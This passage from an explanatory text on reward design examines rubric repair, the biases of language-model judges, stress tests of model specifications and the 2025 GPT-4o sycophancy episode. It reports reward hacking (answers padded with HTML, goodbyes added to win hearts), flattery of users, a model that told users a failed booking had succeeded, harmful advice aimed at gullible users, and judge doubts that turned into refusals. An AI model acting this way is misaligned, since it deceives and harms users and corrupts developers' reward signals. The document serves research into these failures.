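*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics before training. In each round, an attacker writes a flawed answer meant to pass every criterion. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms that the flaw is serious, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. For example, if a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also puts Paris in Asia would get full marks. The repair adds a check for that error.

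They tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws, so writing an actual flawed answer mattered. The average number of criteria hardly changed, which suggests that the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

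Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models on rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though sometimes by very little. In a comparison that adjusts for answer length, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and to 22.8% with the best competing ones. The newer Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4% and 42.2%, respectively. GPT-4.1 judged all these comparisons. Unlike the dropout study, this one didn't track a second judge's score during training, so the evidence that repair reduces reward hacking is indirect.

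The repair process also fixes only flaws that let a bad answer get a perfect score. An answer to the chest pain question that omits the ambulance fails a stated criterion, so it can't get full marks and doesn't count as a successful attack. The repaired rubric still weights all criteria equally and uses the fraction met as the reward, so a model could fail the vital criterion and make up the points on others. An attacker could expose this flaw by looking for a bad answer that scores higher than a good one, which is the test *ImpossibleRubrics* uses.

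## Language-model judges and the meaning of "good"

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, but many developers simply ask a judge how good, helpful or harmless an answer is. In a typical prompt, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), the judge must choose the better of two answers by considering factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must also ignore length, although more detail usually takes more words. We can learn what a judge responds to by changing an answer in one known way and checking whether the score changes.

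*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores average out over many answers, but a consistent bias, such as extra points for length or flattery, lets a model raise its score by producing more of whatever the bias favours. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small Qwen model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Although the prompt included the correct answer, the judge's scores kept rising sharply after the trained model's accuracy on the test problems had peaked. The trained model had begun to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags.

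### Edits that should change the verdict

Most tests of judges look for bias. The tester reorders, reformats or pads an answer and checks that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gives every answer 3 out of 5 passes all of these tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measured two things:

S = share of edits that preserve the quality after which the verdict stays the same

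R = share of edits that change the quality after which the verdict changes

S measures the judge's invariance and R its responsiveness. A judge that always answers 3 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, yet S and R average ½ for each, so Chen and colleagues report them separately.

The quality they tested was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model edited the claims, and a model from a different family checked that the facts were unchanged. Three people then decided which sentence, if either, claimed too much, without knowing which had been edited. A type of edit counted only if the annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. The final test used 246 pairs with a changed claim and 96 with only a change of style, out of 478 edited pairs.

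Seven judges from a third set of model families graded the claims. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the style edits. Without this step, a judge whose verdicts changed at random would look responsive. The table illustrates some of the edits with an invented claim, "When taken early, the drug may reduce pain in some adults", and gives the average results for the seven judges.

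| Edit | Example | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | "some adults" becomes "all adults" | 45% |
| Remove a condition | "when taken early" disappears | 38% |
| Widen the population | "adults" becomes "people" | 30% |
| Add an intensifier | "reduce" becomes "markedly reduce" | 24% |
| Remove a hedge | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 21% |
| Reorder the clauses | "The drug may reduce pain…" comes first | 8% |
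| Change the formatting | the claim becomes a bullet point | 3% |

Overall, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges failed to respond to about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561. Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict after 9% of the edits that mattered and 2% of those that didn't. All seven judges responded more often when a claim was changed to cover more cases (38% on average) than when it was made more certain (26%).

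If a judge gives "may reduce" and "reduces" the same score, GRPO gives both answers the same advantage, so this reward doesn't discourage the overconfident one. Even a slight bias towards confident prose would then lead training to favour the overconfident answer.

The judges may be worse than these figures suggest. The figures exclude the two style edits that lengthened a sentence, because the annotators disagreed about whether the additions changed the claim. Sensitivity to length is one of the best-known biases of judges, so including those edits would probably have lowered S. R also counts any change of verdict, even one in favour of the exaggerated claim. On the other hand, a judge may detect a small exaggeration and reasonably keep the same verdict.

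The study tested only overclaiming, across four domains, and does not report results by domain. Repeating it for "helpful" would first require edits that people agree make an answer less helpful. Deleting a paragraph of background, for example, might help an expert but confuse a beginner.

### How much agreement proves

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it picks the preferred answer in a public set of labelled pairs. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to pick the preferred answer using only surface features, such as length, punctuation, counts of hedging words and short strings of characters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

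| Set of answer pairs | Surface features alone |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

RewardBench was designed to keep judges from scoring well by preferring long answers, but it overcorrected, and picking the shorter answer is now right for 59.7% of the pairs. Choosing by length came closest to chance on RM-Bench, because it includes each answer in three styles and pairs answers across those styles.

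A judge that matches two thirds of the MT-Bench votes has therefore not shown that it can assess anything beyond surface form. The comparison is slightly unfair because short strings of characters carry some of an answer's content. People may also really prefer longer answers, in which case length is part of what the votes measure. Chen and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

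High agreement can also mislead when nearly all the cases are alike. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with two experts on whether a simulated counsellor's behaviour in 100 dialogues was harmful. They agreed in 78% to 87% of cases, but *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If an expert and a judge each called 90% of dialogues harmful at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If their actual agreement is 88%, kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. *MHSafeEval* describes its results as strong alignment, although a kappa of 0.33 is only "fair" agreement on the usual scale.

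Asking several judges doesn't settle the matter. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, found that judges agreed much less about harm than about defence. It also warns that judges can agree with each other and still disagree with experts, because they may share a mistake.

### The same answer in different company

A language-model judge can rate the same answer differently depending on what else is in its prompt. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had a model answer a question, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum, and then answer it again after seeing statements from six named people. Judges rated the final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the six statements in the prompt. Any systematic difference between the two ratings comes from the judge.

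The statements changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the average estimated probability that an answer endorsed a particular false claim rose from 14% without the statements to 33% when all six people made that claim.

They also changed the ratings of identical answers, in opposite directions for different judges. Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ones when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, while Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. Averaging the ratings of such a panel could hide the effect, even though nearly every judge is affected.

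The judges disagreed even without the statements. Agreement among the four smaller models was 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check what the ratings meant, Guerra and colleagues gave the judges answers known to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when the judges also had the correct answer. Larger judges may do better, but any developer with a few dozen answers of known quality can run this check before using a judge as a reward.

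When a judge scores a whole GRPO group in one prompt, each answer also appears beside others. Competing answers differ from six people's opinions, so we can't assume the effect is the same size. But the developer can run the same comparison by scoring some answers both alone and in their group.

A judge may also follow its instructions correctly when those instructions specify the wrong quality. In a study of agents that plan a trip together, the booking agent had the wrong destination, and the hallucination rate reported by a judge rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents could read each other's messages. The judge's instructions were to flag anything incompatible with the facts, so it also flagged an agent that wrote, in effect, "the booking says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

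Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, rescored the outputs, separating agents' own assertions from claims they attributed to others. For assertions alone, the increase of 0.265 became a change of −0.021, indistinguishable from zero. In 49 of 50 messages from the other agents, the wrong destination appeared only as someone else's claim. Rodrigues withdrew the earlier conclusion that errors had spread between the agents. Three language models produced the new labels, and people have not yet checked them. If used as a reward, the original judge would have penalised an agent for pointing out a teammate's mistake.

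### Right order, moving scale

Suppose a paralegal rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A language-model judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them in the same order as the paralegal, but its scores mark none of them as usable, while the paralegal's scores mark three.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 language-model judges, each a combination of model and prompt, with 4,501 ratings by people experienced in the relevant occupations. When a worker had rated two answers differently, 25 of the 33 judges ranked them in the same order at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The best judge reached 66%. A simple program that used only which words the answers contained reached 64%, although it had the advantage of training on 36,649 of the workers' ratings.

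The judges differed far more in the share of answers they rated acceptable. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 3.0% of answers acceptable, the workers 61.1%, and Llama-3.3-70B 97.9%, with almost every answer getting the same score from Llama. Each answer was rated by only one worker, so any single disagreement may be due to the worker's error. But random errors by workers can't explain a gap of 95 percentage points between two judges rating the same answers.

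Order within a task says nothing about level across tasks. If we multiply all the scores for one task by a positive number and add a constant, the order stays the same, but the average can become anything we like. This matters when a developer averages scores across prompts into one reward. In the following invented example, a judge with a scale that stretches compares two policies on two prompts:

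| Prompt | Policy A, worker | Policy B, worker | Policy A, judge | Policy B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Write a condolence letter | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The judge picks the better answer to each prompt but still picks the worse policy, because it scores the contract summaries 1 point apart when they should be 3 apart, and the letters 4 points apart when they should be 1 apart. If its only error had been to mark every letter 2 points too low, it would have picked the better policy, because both averages would have fallen by the same amount. That error would matter if the policies answered different prompts, or if the reward depended on reaching a fixed score.

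GRPO avoids part of this problem because it computes advantages within a group, which cancels any shift or stretch applied to all the group's answers. If each group contained one answer from each policy, the better answer would get an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1 for both prompts. But this also discards the fact that the difference between the contract summaries is three times as large as the difference between the letters, so a model could lose a lot on contracts to gain a little on letters. And if the developer adds the judge's score to a second reward term before computing advantages, the stretch determines how much the judge's score counts relative to that term on each prompt.

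A judge can get better at ordering the answers to a task while its average scores for each task become less like people's. Lyu and Thompson changed one fine-tuned judge's prompt to include examples and present all the answers to a task together. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 60% to 66%, but the correlation between the judge's and the workers' average scores for each task fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The judge's scores now mainly reflected an answer's rank within its set. The same trade-off appeared on a separate set of tasks and workers, though only this judge showed it so clearly.

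### Stress-testing written principles

Developers also try to define "good" more precisely by writing principles in documents called model specifications or constitutions and having judges apply them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests on which such principles give no clear guidance.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request in which serving one value would undermine the other, then wrote variants in which the user leaned towards one side. In one request, a user about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. After refusals and unfinished texts were removed, more than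 410,000 requests remained.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed the twelve answers on this scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so high disagreement means that at least two models were at least 3 points apart.

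Among about 300,000 distinct requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The requests were designed to cause conflict, so the figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use.

Next, they checked whether five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's own specification, then the only detailed one available to the public. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the whole specification, a request and an answer, and classified the answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A majority of the judges found all five models non-compliant on 0.7% of the requests where the models' answers were most alike and 9.7% of those where they differed most.

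Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different answers all fail, the specification may leave no way to comply. In one case, refusing a risky but possibly legitimate request violated the principle "assume best intentions", and granting it violated the safety rules. The argument is good when someone has identified the contradiction. Otherwise, five failures could also mean that all five models ignored a clear rule, or that the graders misread it.

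The graders often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 in 35.5% and Gemini in 36.5%. Agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 67.5% to 76.8%, and kappa for all three was 0.42. If one grader's objection is enough to count as a failure, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%.

Neither grader is simply stricter than the other, as two of these disagreements show. In one, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 judged the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude counted the omission of two established theories as a failure of accuracy. In the other, a model described a simplified method for assessing loans. Claude accepted the answer as educational, but o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

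Unanimous approval can also hide differences in how useful the answers are. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to make a weapon at home, all the OpenAI models refused. Only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but every answer counted as compliant. A reward for compliance alone would give a model no incentive to offer those suggestions.

### A defect, or room for judgement

Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement between graders mainly as a sign that the text needs clearer definitions or more examples. This is a natural view for a reward specification. If o3 and Claude interpret the rule on accuracy differently, training with each grader uses a different reward, even though the written principle is the same.

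By contrast, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters sometimes disagree because the task is *indeterminate*, meaning that more than one rating is correct. Whether a comment is toxic may depend on the culture, and whether a long answer is helpful may depend on the reader. Giving each such item a single "correct" label misrepresents what people think and can make a good judge look bad.

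Suppose that 100 people rate a comment. Of these, 30 find it clearly toxic, 30 find it clearly not toxic, and 40 think either answer is reasonable. When forced to choose, 10 of those 40 answer "toxic" and 30 answer "not toxic". The total is 40 votes to 60, so the comment is labeled "not toxic". Suppose a language-model judge has the same distribution of ratings as the people, but outputs "toxic" three times out of four when it rates both answers as reasonable. It then outputs "toxic" 60% of the time and appears to be wrong. A second judge rates the comment clearly toxic 10% of the time, clearly not toxic 30% of the time, and open to either answer 60% of the time. If it splits the open cases evenly, its outputs match the human votes exactly, even though its underlying ratings are distributed differently.

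The remedy is to ask people for every answer they consider reasonable instead of making them choose one. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual validation method picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. This result comes from a single set of comments.

The same question could help sort Zhang's cases. Suppose both graders of the science curriculum list every verdict they consider reasonable. If each accepts only its own, the specification supports two incompatible readings and needs a rule about omissions. If both accept either verdict, the text leaves the matter open, perhaps deliberately, since a rule for every case would give bad results in cases its writers hadn't foreseen. Zhang's graders could answer "ambiguous", but the analysis counted that as a problem, along with "non-compliant", so a response within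 the permitted range could count as a failure.

Training removes the room for judgement that the text leaves, unless the reward preserves it. Suppose two ways of answering are both acceptable, and a judge approves the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, so their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With the penalty from the wrong-drawer analysis, training multiplies the probability of each by exp(r/β), where r is its average reward. If the model starts out using both equally often and β is 0.05, the odds become exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55 to 1, and the model uses the first 98% of the time.

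*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that doubts shared by several judges became outright refusals in the model they trained, and that replacing a single judge with a jury did not prevent this. A developer could avoid the problem by giving both answers the same reward when both are acceptable, but would first have to find out from people which cases those are.

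## User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also collect ratings from a chatbot's users. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for its answers, and in April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as a reward term in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or praising them even when a correction would serve them better.

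### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

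The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Neither account gives the signal's weight or explains how OpenAI turned ratings of old answers into scores for new ones.

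Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI had discussed the risk.

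The testers' impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers, and OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

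### One button, two qualities

A program can record a thumbs-up without error, but the record doesn't include the user's reason for giving it. The user may have found the answer correct, pleasant or flattering, and which of these matters most depends on the conversation.

Suppose that half of rated conversations are about spreadsheet formulas and the other half are about family quarrels. In each, the user starts out wrongly believing that his formula works or that his sister owes him an apology. The table gives invented shares of rated answers that receive a thumbs-up.

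| Conversation | Model corrects the user | Model agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | 90% | 20% |
| Quarrel with a sister | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 65% | 50% |

A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it fails, so their rating depends on whether the answer was useful. They can't test advice about a quarrel this way, so they rate it by how much it agrees with them.

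Now suppose that all the other reward terms together give a correction 0.2 points more than agreement in both conversations. If the share of thumbs-ups enters the reward with weight w, the correction's lead becomes

0.2 + 0.7w for the formula

0.2 − 0.4w for the quarrel

Increasing w strengthens the model's incentive to be honest about formulas and weakens its incentive to be honest about quarrels. Once w exceeds 0.5, the model gets more reward for telling the user that his sister is in the wrong than for answering honestly. OpenAI said that the new signals weakened its primary one, which would correspond to w rising above 0.5.

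A developer who pooled the ratings from all conversations would miss the problem. Corrections receive more thumbs-ups on average, so the developer would conclude that users reward honesty. But a model that corrects formulas and agrees about quarrels gets 85% approval, compared with 65% for one that always corrects. An A/B test would therefore show a large improvement, and tests of mathematics and coding would show no harm.

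The behaviour that the pooled rating favours also depends on how people use the chatbot. If quarrels make up 80% of conversations instead of half, corrections average 50% and agreement averages 68%, so the ratings now favour agreement overall, even though the formula and the users' tastes are the same. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

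### Tests that already existed

Developers usually take a thumbs-up to mean that the answer served the user. A thumbs-up for a demonstrably false answer is evidence against that reading, and so is a rating that rises when an answer is changed only to match the user's opinion. If the reward term meant only that users press the button, no fact about an answer could show it to be wrong. OpenAI's A/B test counted thumbs-ups too, so that part of the test was not an independent check on the reward. The term also fails the third question whenever an equally good correction gets 90% approval in one conversation and 40% in another.

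OpenAI could have tested the new model for sycophancy before release with SycophancyEval, a set of tests from 2023. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes one part, in which a model assesses the same piece of work after the user has claimed to like it, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. Any change in the assessment therefore comes from what the user said. Other parts suggest a wrong answer to a factual question or ask the model whether it is sure. As with driving rewards, OpenAI could also have checked the thumbs-based reward before training, by using it to score pairs of candid and flattering answers.

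A good score on such tests might still have been misleading. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning they rated the model highly for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on SycophancyEval and on a test of toxic language did not differ from those of the original model.

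The usual remedies had limited effect. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores. In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When a second model removed problematic conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

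The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues had written the gameable ones to be gullible or dependent, though the result held even when the model wasn't told this. The problem with the GPT-4o update was also much easier to detect, because the flattery was widespread enough to be obvious within two days. A general benchmark was more likely to catch that than to catch a model that misbehaves with one user in fifty. To find the rarer misbehavior, the developer has to read conversations from the training data, particularly those that users rated highly.

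### What caused the flattery

OpenAI knows what it put into the update, what its tests showed and how the released model behaved, but it is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened the reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said more firmly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

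OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the thumbs ratings to find out how much they contributed, and neither account reports such a comparison. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including any thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Meta ran a comparison of this kind with a different button, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users of its chatbot gave to about one answer in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get this reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight of the predicted reaction and keeping the weights of helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a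 million prompts in an A/B test.

| Weight of "Love" | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%, which is too narrow if the same users sent many of the prompts.

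Users often give a heart when they end a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye even when users were not ending the conversation, sometimes in every turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which fits the invented example above.

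Han and colleagues checked their predictor against ten earlier versions of the chatbot and found that its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. But this shows only that it predicts Love reactions. The falling helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on expert annotators' choices, and without it the experiment would have looked like a success. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted Love reactions only when an answer is already helpful, instead of adding the two scores.

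They did not measure sycophancy, but a friendlier tone may increase it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief.

User approval can't be the whole cause of sycophancy, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. The models first learn to continue text, then to imitate example answers, and then train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finally train on verifiable rewards. The researchers used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer after the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it agrees with an opinion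 the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their assumptions. The table averages the results for the three models.

| Measure | Text only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Perez | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| ELEPHANT | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later rise was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which went from 82% to 94% when the model trained on verifiable rewards.

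Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than people's preferences. Their evidence is strong for these three models, but it doesn't rule out the thumbs ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Their preference data consisted of chosen and rejected answers, and live user ratings added to an existing model are a different reward. The table also suggests that "sycophancy" names several qualities. Learning from example answers made all three models better at defending correct answers but also more inclined to share users' opinions and validate them. A developer who tracks only one of these measures could report progress while another gets worse.

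### Whether people approve of bad advice

A study published in *Science* in March 2026 tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, such as forging a signature. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received a sycophantic answer became up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, yet they preferred the models that gave such answers. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, delivering the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference.

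Naveed and Fain compared accuracy and approval by giving GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, another version was instructed to put agreement first, and a baseline had no such instruction. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people used the versions to discuss policy questions, and 198 others used them to improve their emails. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the final emails did not differ significantly in quality.

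The policy questions were matters of opinion, so these participants were not marking the model down for stating correct facts. They may have disliked its bluntness, even though its instructions were to be respectful. Surprisingly, the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest difference. Extra flattery may also add little when a model is already as agreeable as the baseline, which shared users' opinions 71.7% of the time on one test.

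Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could leave users with false beliefs received a higher rate of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The higher rates don't prove that users preferred the risky answers, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different ones.

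The same research suggests that not every learned measure of preference makes the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky answers and had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose the best of up to 32 responses to each. Its choices contained about as many risky answers as a random selection would, so it gave little protection but did not amplify the problem in the way that raw thumbs-ups might.

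### New release tests

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy during its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to improve its evaluations and A/B tests, publish known limitations with each update, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Under these rules, the testers' remark that the model felt off could have stopped the April release. However, volunteers given early access might have liked the model as much as the users in the A/B test did.

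OpenAI also said that it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. This should help where users come to regret what the model did for them. In the Claude data, users gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which they had sent messages written by the model and then regretted it. But they gave more than average to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs with the model's encouragement, and most of those users still held the beliefs when they acted on them. They might give another thumbs-up if asked again a month later, so a developer would have to check whether the beliefs were true.
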